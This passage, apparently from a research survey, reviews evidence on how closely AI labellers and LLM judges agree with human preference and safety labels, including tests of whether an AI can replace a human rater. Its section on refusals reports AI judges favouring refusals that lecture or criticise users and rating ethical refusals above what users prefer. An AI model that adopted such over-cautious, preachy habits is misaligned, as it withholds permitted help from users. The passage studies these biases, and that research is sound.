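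These scores are dated, since no developer would choose a 2023 pretrained model of this size as a labeller today, but they still show that an AI labeller's agreement on helpfulness is a poor guide to its agreement on harmlessness. On helpfulness, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's labels scored only three points below PaLM 2's best. On harmlessness, the gap was 26 points, or 15 with solved examples, which a developer who checked only the helpfulness labels would have missed.

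### Newer models on stored labels

More capable models have not agreed much more often with stored labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Specialist safety annotators wrote the prompts, and three people judged each pair. The models matched the human majority on 62 to 71 percent of all pairs, but on less than 60 percent of those about self-harm.

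This is lower than PaLM 2's 72.1 percent, even though a majority vote should be easier to match than a single crowdworker. But the models could also answer that the two responses were equally safe, so guessing at random would match only a third of the time. The pairs also came from a range of models and covered topics where even specialists may find it hard to say which response is safer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant raise an objection that applies to every test of this kind. If most of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a labeller that favours responses with apologies will match people as often as one that recognises harm. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show which kind of labeller is being tested, and the one that favours apologies will fail on data where an apology doesn't indicate a safe response.

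*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on overall quality, which is closer to helpfulness, using 400 comparisons with stored human labels from MT-Bench, a benchmark of questions in eight categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels most often, at 71.0 percent, compared with 69.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The difference is six pairs, well within the margin of error of about five points on each figure. Ties counted as a separate answer here too, so 71.0 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.549. With only two possible answers, in shuffled order, agreement of about 77 percent would give the same kappa.

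Soumik got these results by asking for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning, then asking again with the responses in the opposite order and recording a tie if the verdicts differed. With a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 had matched only about 58 percent of the same labels. The gain of 11.5 points is several times larger than any Lee and colleagues achieved by changing the prompt. Some of it may come from the tie rule, which gives the model more chances to match human labels that were ties.

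Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared the judgments of seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. They separately measured how often each AI judge agreed with users who had picked one particular model's response and how often it agreed with users who had picked the opponent's.

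Their main interest was in when AI judgments, corrected with a small set of human labels, estimate a model's win rate more precisely than the same human labels would alone. For a judge whose two rates both equal q, this is possible only if

(2q − 1)² ≥ 1/2, which means q ≥ 0.854.

None of the seven judges met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. A judge with unequal rates always meets it if the two rates average 85.4 percent, so the average was below about 85 percent for every judge. One response in each pair came from Alpaca-13B, a weak model from 2023, so many pairs may have had a fairly obvious winner.

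Each Chatbot Arena vote comes from one user, so some of the remaining disagreement probably reflects careless or idiosyncratic votes. But HH-RLHF has been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its labels, which could raise their agreement without making them better at judging unfamiliar pairs.

### Newer models on new labels

Other researchers have checked newer AI labellers against human judgments collected for the purpose. Their samples are much smaller, but some of these studies include a human baseline from the same items, which Lee and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF lacked.

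In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano each judged 200 pairs of answers to HH-RLHF prompts, with one answer from a newly trained policy and the other a reference response. GPT-5-nano agreed with the two researchers on 75.5 and 75.0 percent of the pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 78.0 percent. With only 200 pairs, a gap of three points could easily be chance. The policy's win rates were also similar, at 70.0 and 71.5 percent according to the researchers and 68.5 percent according to GPT-5-nano, even though GPT-5-nano disagreed with each researcher on about a quarter of the pairs. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate, but each one remains as a separate label in preference data.

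*SHARD* (2026) reports separate results for helpfulness and harmlessness. Three crowdworkers and Google's Gemma 4 31B compared 50 pairs of responses to prompts from a safety dataset, choosing the more helpful and the more harmless response or calling a tie. The model matched the human majority on about 76 percent of the helpfulness comparisons and 82 percent of the harmlessness comparisons. The difference is only about three pairs, so it is no evidence that harmlessness has become easier to label than helpfulness.

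The choice of labeller can matter even among recent models. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three models' overall preferences with the human majority on outputs from AI systems that assist scientists. GPT-5 Thinking matched the majority on 75.3 percent of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 on 50.0 percent, with margins of error of about ten points. A majority vote of the three models matched it on 69.2 percent, below the best two models alone.

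GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same agreement rate, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from these figures, was about 56 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was probably higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro because that model more often chose the system that people also usually preferred.

The highest agreement figures come from tests in which the AI judges one response or conversation at a time. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash used 20 written principles to rate the severity of safety problems on a scale from 1 to 5. On 80 examples, the models' scores for final responses exactly matched a human rater's 86.7 percent of the time, while two human raters matched each other 84.3 percent of the time. When the researchers reduced the scores to safe or unsafe, the kappa between models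 and people was 0.741. Of the newer studies, this one is closest to the original constitutional method because written principles guided the ratings. However, the ratings weren't preference labels, and a labeller that can tell safe from unsafe responses may still struggle to choose between two safe ones.

*DailySafe* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, the most recent model in any of these studies, to judge an assistant's safety and helpfulness in everyday conversations that included images. Researchers audited 300 conversations and agreed with the model on safety in 269 (89.7 percent) and on helpfulness in 264 (88.0 percent). They also reviewed each disagreement individually. If they revised their own judgments after seeing the model's verdict, this would have raised the agreement rate, because they would not have re-examined cases where they and the model had made the same mistake.

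The errors in *DailySafe* also overlapped. The model and the auditors disagreed on safety in 31 conversations and on helpfulness in 36. They disagreed on both in 28, whereas about four would be expected if the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated. The model may have misjudged both qualities because it misunderstood what was happening. With this much overlap, labels for one quality are little use as a check on labels for the other.

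### Old and new results compared

The table compares the older and newer results. For studies that tested several models or prompts, it shows either the best result or a range. The last column shows how often people agreed with one another on the same items.

| Study and AI labeller | Items | Human reference | Harmlessness or safety | Helpfulness or overall quality | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
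| Lee and colleagues: PaLM 2 Large | 3,000–4,000 stored HH-RLHF pairs per task | One crowdworker | 72% | 69% | – |
| Yang and colleagues: preference models trained on LLaMA-30B labels | 2,000 stored HH-RLHF pairs | One crowdworker | 57% | 66% | – |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant: 11 models | 2,303 stored pairs, ties allowed | Majority of three | 62–71% | – | – |
| Soumik: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 400 stored MT-Bench pairs, ties allowed | Stored label | – | 71% | – |
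| *Training AI Co-Scientists*: GPT-5 Thinking | New pairs of scientific outputs | Majority | – | 75% | – |
| *Reward Shaping*: GPT-5-nano | 200 new pairs on HH-RLHF prompts | Each of two researchers | – | 75–76% | 78% |
| *SHARD*: Gemma 4 31B | 50 new pairs, ties allowed | Majority of three | 82% | 76% | – |
| *Chain of Risk*: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 80 responses rated from 1 to 5 | Individual raters | 87% | – | 84% |
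| *DailySafe*: Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 conversations, yes or no | Researchers' audit | 90% | 88% | – |

Agreement rises towards the bottom of the table. Better models may be one reason, but two other changes could each raise agreement by themselves. The items change from pairs to single responses and conversations, and the human reference changes from one crowdworker's quick choice to a majority or an audit. In the four rows that use stored labels, no labeller gets much above 70 percent, whether it dates from 2023 or 2025.

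Measuring how much AI labellers have improved would require running a 2026 model on the pairs that PaLM 2 labelled and having several people judge those pairs again. None of these studies did both. Without the new human judgments, a score of 75 percent on HH-RLHF could mean that the new model still makes many mistakes, or that it is close to the highest score that the crowdworkers' inconsistent labels allow.

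## Tests of whether an AI label can replace a human rater's

How often an AI must agree with human raters to replace one depends on the task. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) concluded that Gemini 1.5 Pro could replace a rater on a dataset of word associations, though it matched the majority of raters only 39 percent of the time. They could not conclude the same about GPT-4o on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, even though it matched the majority 68 percent of the time. The word associations had 16 possible answers, and two people agreed only 33 percent of the time, while the comparisons had three possible answers and people agreed 66 percent of the time. A raw agreement rate also lacks a rule for deciding whether the AI can replace a rater. Calderon and colleagues supply one by measuring the AI and each human rater against the same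 group of people.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The researchers hold out one rater at a time. For each item, they work out what share of the remaining raters chose the AI's label and what share chose the held-out rater's label. Whoever has the larger share wins the item, and a tie counts for both. The AI beats the held-out rater if

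W_AI > W_rater − ε

by a statistically significant amount, where each W is the share of items won or tied. The margin ε gives the AI a head start because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison for every rater, correct for the number of comparisons, and pass the AI if it beats at least half of the raters.

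As a small example, suppose three crowdworkers and an AI each choose the better response, 1 or 2, in six pairs:

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cara | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With Cara held out, the AI wins pairs 3 and 4, where it sides with Ana and Ben and she doesn't. Cara wins pair 6, and the rest are ties. The AI therefore wins or ties five pairs and Cara four. The same count for each rater gives:

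| Held-out rater | AI wins or ties | Rater wins or ties | AI's lead | Within the 0.1 margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | −0.17 | No |
| Ben | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Cara | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | +0.17 | Yes |

Six pairs are far too few for any of these results to be statistically significant. If the same pattern repeated over 180 pairs, the results against Ben and Cara would be significant, and the AI would pass with two raters out of three.

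Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the chatbot comparisons and the dataset most like preference labelling. GPT-4o did at least as well there as the held-out expert on 77 percent of comparisons, averaged over the experts. But most comparisons had labels from only two experts, so holding one out left only one person's labels to compare against, and each expert had labelled only about 82 comparisons. The small amount of data may therefore explain the failure as much as poor judgment does.

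An overall result can also hide differences between criteria. In a dataset on emotional support for queer young people, all six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria. An AI labeller that passes on helpfulness therefore needs a separate test on harmlessness.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test works only if the same people label many of the items and the dataset records who they were. But preference data often come from a large pool of workers who each judge a few pairs. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three creators of the earlier test, removes this requirement. This was necessary because 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet the conditions of existing tests.

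AltRA-Test measures what happens to Krippendorff's alpha when an AI takes one place on a human panel. The researchers draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each item. They calculate alpha for these labels (α_h), replace one randomly chosen label per item with the AI's, and calculate alpha again (α_m). They do this 300 times. The AI passes if, in at least 95 percent of the repetitions,

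α_m − α_h + 0.1 · (1 − α_h) > 0

Since 1 − α is the panel's disagreement relative to chance, the last term allows disagreement to rise by at most 10 percent.

In the six-pair example, the raters split two to one on pairs 3, 4 and 5. They disagree in 6 of the 18 comparisons between two raters' labels on the same pair, a rate of 0.333. Two labels drawn at random from the raters' eight 1s and ten 2s would disagree at a rate of 0.523. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333/0.523 = 0.36, and with the margin, it can fall to 0.30.

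The new alpha depends on whose labels the AI replaces. Pair 6 always becomes a split, because the AI is alone in choosing response 1. If the AI also replaces Cara on pair 3, that pair becomes unanimous, and alpha stays at 0.36 if no other split changes. But if the AI never replaces a dissenting rater, there are four splits and alpha drops to 0.16. This happens in 8 of 27 draws, or about 30 percent, even before the researchers resample the pairs. The limit is 5 percent, so the AI fails the test.

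The 10 percent margin is more generous than it sounds because only two of the three comparisons within each three-label panel involve the AI. If the AI uses each label about as often as people do, a 10 percent rise in the panel's disagreement corresponds to a 15 percent rise in disagreement between the AI and a person. If people have an alpha of 0.28 with one another, an AI could therefore pass with an alpha of just over 0.17 with a person, given enough data.

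Omar and colleagues chose the margin using simulated raters, for whom they knew the right answers. With 200 items, an AI that was more accurate than the simulated raters passed 98 percent of the time, and a less accurate one passed about 1 percent. With 100 items, the more accurate AI passed 88 percent, which is why they recommend at least 100. But these simulations had four possible labels. With two, as in a preference label without ties, the more accurate AI passed 82 percent even with 200 items, so a developer checking preference labels would probably need more than 100.

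### Results on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every medium, which left 201 model-dataset pairings. Models passed in 71 pairings (35 percent) when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 (47 percent) when the researchers counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods. The second figure somewhat overstates the models' performance, because several attempts on the same items give a model more chances to pass by luck.

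Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with its best prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same number as Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model. Models that passed with the full 300 items typically needed about 111 of them to pass.

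One image dataset had independent correct answers, so the researchers could check the test against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer and people usually find it, but people recognise everyday objects far more reliably than they agree on which response is better.

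### Safety ratings and general preferences

Two of the text datasets have labels similar to those developers use for harmlessness and helpfulness. The first, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study how different people judge safety. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question. The second, MultiPref, contains pairs of responses, and four people rated their preference for each pair on a five-point scale.

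The table shows alpha for panels of three people and for panels in which a model has replaced one of them:

| Panel | DICES-350, step-by-step prompt | DICES-350, best prompt | Passes on DICES-350 with best prompt | MultiPref, step-by-step prompt | MultiPref, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| With Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
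| With Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.06 | 0.10 | No | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.10 | 0.12 | No | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| With GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.16 | 0.19 | Yes | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| With GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.16 | 0.19 | Yes | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| With Qwen3-14B | 0.16 | 0.16 | No | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| With Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.09 | No | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| With Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 0.22 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| With Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.12 | No | 0.14 | 0.24 |
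| With Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.15 | No | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| With Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.14 | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the step-by-step prompt, ten of the 11 models lowered alpha on the safety conversations. On general preferences, the three Gemini models kept alpha level or raised it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's alpha of 0.33 corresponds to about 0.36 between the model and a person, compared with 0.28 between two people. In four of the 201 pairings, the model kept alpha level or raised it but still failed the test because the result was too uncertain.

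Compared with a plain instruction, prompts with solved examples raised alpha for nine of the 11 models on DICES-350 but lowered it for eight on MultiPref. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that examples improved PaLM 2's agreement with crowdworkers only on harmlessness.

The two replacement tests give different results on DICES-350. With their best prompts, nine of the 11 models, including all three Gemini models, pass the older Alternative Annotator Test, but only four pass the newer AltRA-Test. This may be partly because only AltRA-Test corrects for chance, so a labeller that called nearly every conversation safe could do well on the Alternative Annotator Test but not on AltRA-Test.

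Aroyo and colleagues flagged 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, and excluded them from their own analysis. Omar and colleagues drew their panels from all 123. Careless ratings probably lowered the human alpha, which would have made the test easier to pass.

### When people barely agree

Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when the human alpha is at least as high as it is on DICES-350. The margin widens as people disagree more, so an AI can pass without any knowledge of the items if people hardly agree at all. In simulations, an AI that assigned labels at random never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6 to 12 percent of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92 percent when alpha was below 0.05.

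Some of the study's real passes fall in this range. On a dataset of synthetic speech ratings, where agreement between people had an alpha of only 0.05, all seven models passed with their best prompts. This means that replacing a person with a model would change little, but it doesn't show that either the people or the models can judge speech.

The Alternative Annotator Test has a related weakness. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make an AI look good by comparing it with weak raters, and they ask anyone who uses the test to report how well the human raters agreed with each other.

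### Differences between rater groups

Both tests treat the raters as one pool, so an AI can pass by agreeing with the largest group. Omar and colleagues simulated this with ten raters split into two groups that had different right answers. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made more random errors than the raters did. When one group was much larger, an AI that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it represented that group's views more accurately than the group's own members did.

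The researchers looked for this in real data by repeating AltRA-Test within 13 overlapping groups of DICES-350 raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four models that passed with the whole pool, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. Omar and colleagues see these failures as a misalignment that the pooled test averages out.

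The evidence for that is weak. All of these failures were narrow, and a failure means only that the data didn't show that the model was good enough. Latinx raters also had the highest alpha of the 13 groups, at 0.25, so models had more agreement to preserve and a slightly smaller margin. Data quality may be part of the explanation, since Aroyo and colleagues flagged 19 raters, including at least three from every other racial group but none of the 22 Latinx raters. Repeating the group tests without the flagged raters would show whether the difference remains. The human alpha was also below the recommended minimum of 0.20 in eight of the 13 groups.

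Which racial group agrees most depends on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latinx raters agreed significantly more than other racial groups on a chance-corrected measure. But by the share of raters who gave the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. In Omar and colleagues' analysis, White raters had the lowest alpha of any group, at 0.14. These results could all be true if White raters gave the same answer to most conversations, because correcting for chance heavily discounts agreement on an answer that raters give most of the time.

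The largest gap Aroyo and colleagues report is between the crowd and specialists. Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of the conversations. On 30 percent, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and on 4 percent it was the reverse. An AI that matched the experts perfectly would therefore disagree with the majority just as often, and might well fail a test that uses the crowd as the reference.

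When minority opinions matter, an AI that raises alpha can also be a problem, because it may raise alpha by always choosing the majority's answer. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, in which an AI fails if it changes alpha too much in either direction. This version needs far more data. With 200 items, a simulated AI exactly as accurate as the people passed only 36 percent of the time.

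### Errors that people and the AI share

Like a plain agreement rate, neither test can detect a mistake that the AI and the raters share. Both tests can also penalize the AI for a correct choice. If response 2 in pair 6 of the example is fluent but false and fooled all three crowdworkers, the AI is right to choose response 1, but both tests still count the pair against it.

Omar and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem, in which each item had one tempting wrong answer that accounted for half of the raters' errors. An AI that was more accurate than the people passed essentially every time when its errors leaned towards the same wrong answers, and 91 percent of the time when only the people's errors did.

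The tests also leave most of the human labels in place. In an AltRA-Test panel, two people can outvote the AI when it makes a mistake they don't share. In the harmlessness data for Constitutional AI, the AI supplied the only label for each pair, so no human could outvote it.

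## Where AI and human labels disagree

An AI labeller can disagree with human labels for several reasons. Sometimes people disagree with one another about a pair of responses, so no label could match them all. The labeller may also lack the skill to judge a pair, for example because it can't check a calculation, or it may have a bias, such as preferring whichever response comes first. A better labeller would reduce the disagreements caused by missing skill and some of those caused by bias, but it still couldn't match everyone when people are divided.

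### Pairs on which people are divided

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of responses that several people had judged. They used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, one of the datasets in the replacement tests, and about 12,000 from HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each response for helpfulness. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

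To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160 percent.

| Cause | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
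| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is there, or matters | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should have attempted the task | 4% | 4% |
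| Comply versus refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse versus refuse | How to decline | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from personal preference rather than careless rating. Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the response pairs on which annotators diverged. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either. The samples are small, so the larger shares could be off by ten percentage points or more. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disagreements over which of two refusals is better are common there and absent from HelpSteer2.

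For a pair that divides people evenly, the most accurate label would be close to 50–50. The researchers tested whether an AI judge recognises such pairs by giving it the option of calling a tie. This is how often it named a winner instead:

| How people had judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
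| They diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The AI judge named a winner less often when people saw little difference between the responses. When people had strong and opposite preferences, it named a winner about as often as when they agreed. This is probably because responses that divide people usually differ visibly, and the judge picks one.

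If raters split evenly on the 39 percent of MultiPref pairs where they diverge, a labeller that made no mistakes on the other 61 percent would still match a randomly chosen rater only about 80 percent of the time. If the splits were uneven, a labeller that sided with the majority could match more often.

Training on human labels doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary preference models trained on human labels also produced similar score gaps whether raters had agreed or disagreed about a pair, even when the training data included every rater's vote. They then trained preference models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Given one pair that raters strongly disagreed on and one they agreed on, the best of these models identified the disputed pair about 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 65 percent on HelpSteer2.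 Standard models did slightly worse than chance.

Disagreement between AI judges may also help identify pairs on which they are more likely to disagree with people. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, had three models compare corrections of ungrammatical English sentences. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the models were unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one. At least three of the four people agreed on a winner for 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split ones. The models' majority verdict matched the human winner on 24 of those 31 (77.4 percent) and 11 of those 19 (57.9 percent).

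The last two figures exclude pairs without a clear human winner, so disagreement among people can't explain much of the drop. A split between AI judges may therefore mean either that people are divided or that the judges find the pair hard. With so few pairs, however, chance alone could produce a 20-point difference. Judging corrections to single sentences is also a much narrower task than judging a chatbot's answers.

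### Refusals

Disagreements about refusals matter most for harmlessness labels, because developers collect them on prompts that a model may have good reason to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested an AI judge on the diverging MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant one 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent, and called the rest ties.

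When both responses were refusals, the researchers compared those that had a certain feature with those that didn't:

| Feature of the refusal | Judge prefers the refusal with it | Judge prefers the one without it | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Proposes a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
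| States plainly that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

Part of this pattern may be a preference for longer answers, since a long refusal has room for advice, a solution and a lecture. If such a judge labelled training data, the policy would still learn to criticise users more often, even though people were divided on these pairs. Instructing the judge to avoid choosing preachy responses, as Constitutional AI's principles do, might help.

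People seem to share some of the judge's preferences. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals with explanations and alternatives over bare refusals. This finding fits the judge's preference for solutions better than its preference for criticism.

AI judges also tend to mark down answers that ask what the user meant. On a set of underspecified prompts, an AI judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible meanings and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. They used one of their preference models to find the 50 most divisive prompts and checked these by hand. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's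 AI judge scored the compliant response higher every time. In six other cases, a model had asked the user for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how AI judges and human users rated ethical refusals, which cite harm or norms, and technical refusals, such as "I can't answer because I lack real-time data". The AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, which Pasch calls "moderation bias". The paper found no such difference for technical refusals.

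Both results can be true, because the direction of the error depends on whose labels serve as the reference. Suppose users choose a compliant answer over an ethical refusal 90 percent of the time, and an AI judge does so 70 percent of the time. The judge prefers compliance overall but still chooses refusals more often than users do. Compared with raters who are evenly divided, the same judge would choose compliance too often. Some human raters also favour caution, and the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, for example, rewarded evasive answers. A developer who compares a judge only with ordinary users could therefore conclude that it is too cautious, while one who compares it only with safety raters could conclude that it is not cautious enough.

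### Mistakes from lack of skill

On a maths problem there is usually a right answer, and a labeller that can't find it has little to go on except how the responses look. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, measured what this does to labels and to the model trained on them. The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, used GPT-3.5 Turbo as their labeller. It reasoned before scoring the responses and saw each pair in both orders. Human evaluators checked a sample of 500 pairs for each main type of prompt. The table gives the labeller's accuracy with ties left out, before and after the researchers changed the method:

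| Type of prompt | Basic labelling | Hybrid labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% (unchanged method) |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | 57% (unchanged method) |
| Maths | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| All | 59% | 68% |

The basic labels were no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, even though each option is either right or wrong. Li and colleagues observed that the labeller tended to score detailed, well-presented responses higher. They suggest that it sometimes lacked the knowledge to answer the question, and sometimes didn't follow the full procedure of solving the problem, checking both responses and then scoring them.

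Their fix, which they call hybrid labelling, splits the task into three steps:

1. The labeller compares each response's final answer with a standard answer, which most public datasets supply.
2. Every response with a correct answer beats every response with a wrong one. Two wrong responses count as equal, and the preference model learns nothing from that pair.
3. If both answers are correct, the labeller compares the reasoning, checking each step.

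The labeller was the same model as before, but it became more accurate because it no longer had to solve the problem. The cost per prompt rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. But the fix needs standard answers, so the researchers applied it only to maths and multiple-choice questions.

They also changed the harmlessness data. They ran 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset through the model they were about to train and kept about 1,000 whose responses GPT-4 judged harmful. The model then rewrote each response to make it harmless, and the rewrite became the preferred response in the pair. GPT-4 therefore judged single responses instead of comparing two, and human evaluators found those judgments right about 88 percent of the time.

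Li and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method, starting from the same version. About 20 annotators judged the models' responses to 240 Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written which. They compared responses in pairs and marked each one as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory response had to be honest, harmless and effectively helpful.

| Model | Satisfactory responses | Preferred over the starting model |
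|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | – |
| Basic labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Basic labels, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic labels, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid labels, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training, the model trained on basic labels was winning more comparisons but giving fewer satisfactory answers. In one example, the user asks for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The starting model gives the line, while the model trained on basic labels quotes much more of the poem and adds a partly wrong interpretation. The annotators liked extra detail in answers that were already correct, so human comparisons alone would have shown an improvement. The drop in satisfactory answers appeared only when the annotators judged each response by itself.

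The satisfaction figures are less precise than they look. The 4.6-point drop amounts to 11 responses out of 240, and the 2.1-point gain to only five, which could easily be chance. Automatic tests give stronger evidence for the drop. The average score on four knowledge, maths and programming benchmarks fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps with basic labels, but stayed at 47.3 with hybrid ones. On a separate test, the share of toxic responses fell from 1.84 percent to 0.76 percent with basic labels and 0.61 percent with hybrid ones.

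However, better labels for one type of prompt didn't reliably produce better answers to that type. The model trained on basic labels improved somewhat on the maths benchmark, while the one trained on hybrid labels did not, despite its much more accurate maths labels. Programming scores held up better with hybrid labels for a while, although the researchers hadn't changed how they labelled code. They suggest that accurate labels mainly keep training from damaging the model in general. Both models got worse with longer training.

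GPT-3.5 Turbo is out of date, and a current model would solve most of these questions by itself. Labellers still have to judge responses to problems they can't solve, but those problems are now harder. A developer can look for such gaps by checking accuracy separately for each type of prompt, since an overall figure of 59 percent doesn't show that accuracy was 78 percent on some prompts and 48 percent on others.

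### Habits of the labeller

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish errors, which come from missing knowledge or weak reasoning, from biases, in which something irrelevant to the task changes the verdict. The simplest example is the order of the responses. Lee and colleagues measured its effect by showing PaLM 2 each pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. The largest version chose the same position both times, and so a different summary, in 18 percent of pairs, compared with 21 percent for the middle version and 56 percent for the smallest. In these cases, the largest version nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the one shown second.

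Position may account for much of the difference in agreement between the three models. If labels match the human choice half the time when position decides a pair, the agreement rates of 78.0, 73.8 and 62.7 percent imply that the models matched people on about 84, 80 and 79 percent of the remaining pairs. The gap between the largest and smallest models then shrinks from 15 points to five. The 79 percent figure probably overstates the smallest model's ability, because the pairs on which position didn't decide its choice are likely to be the easiest ones.

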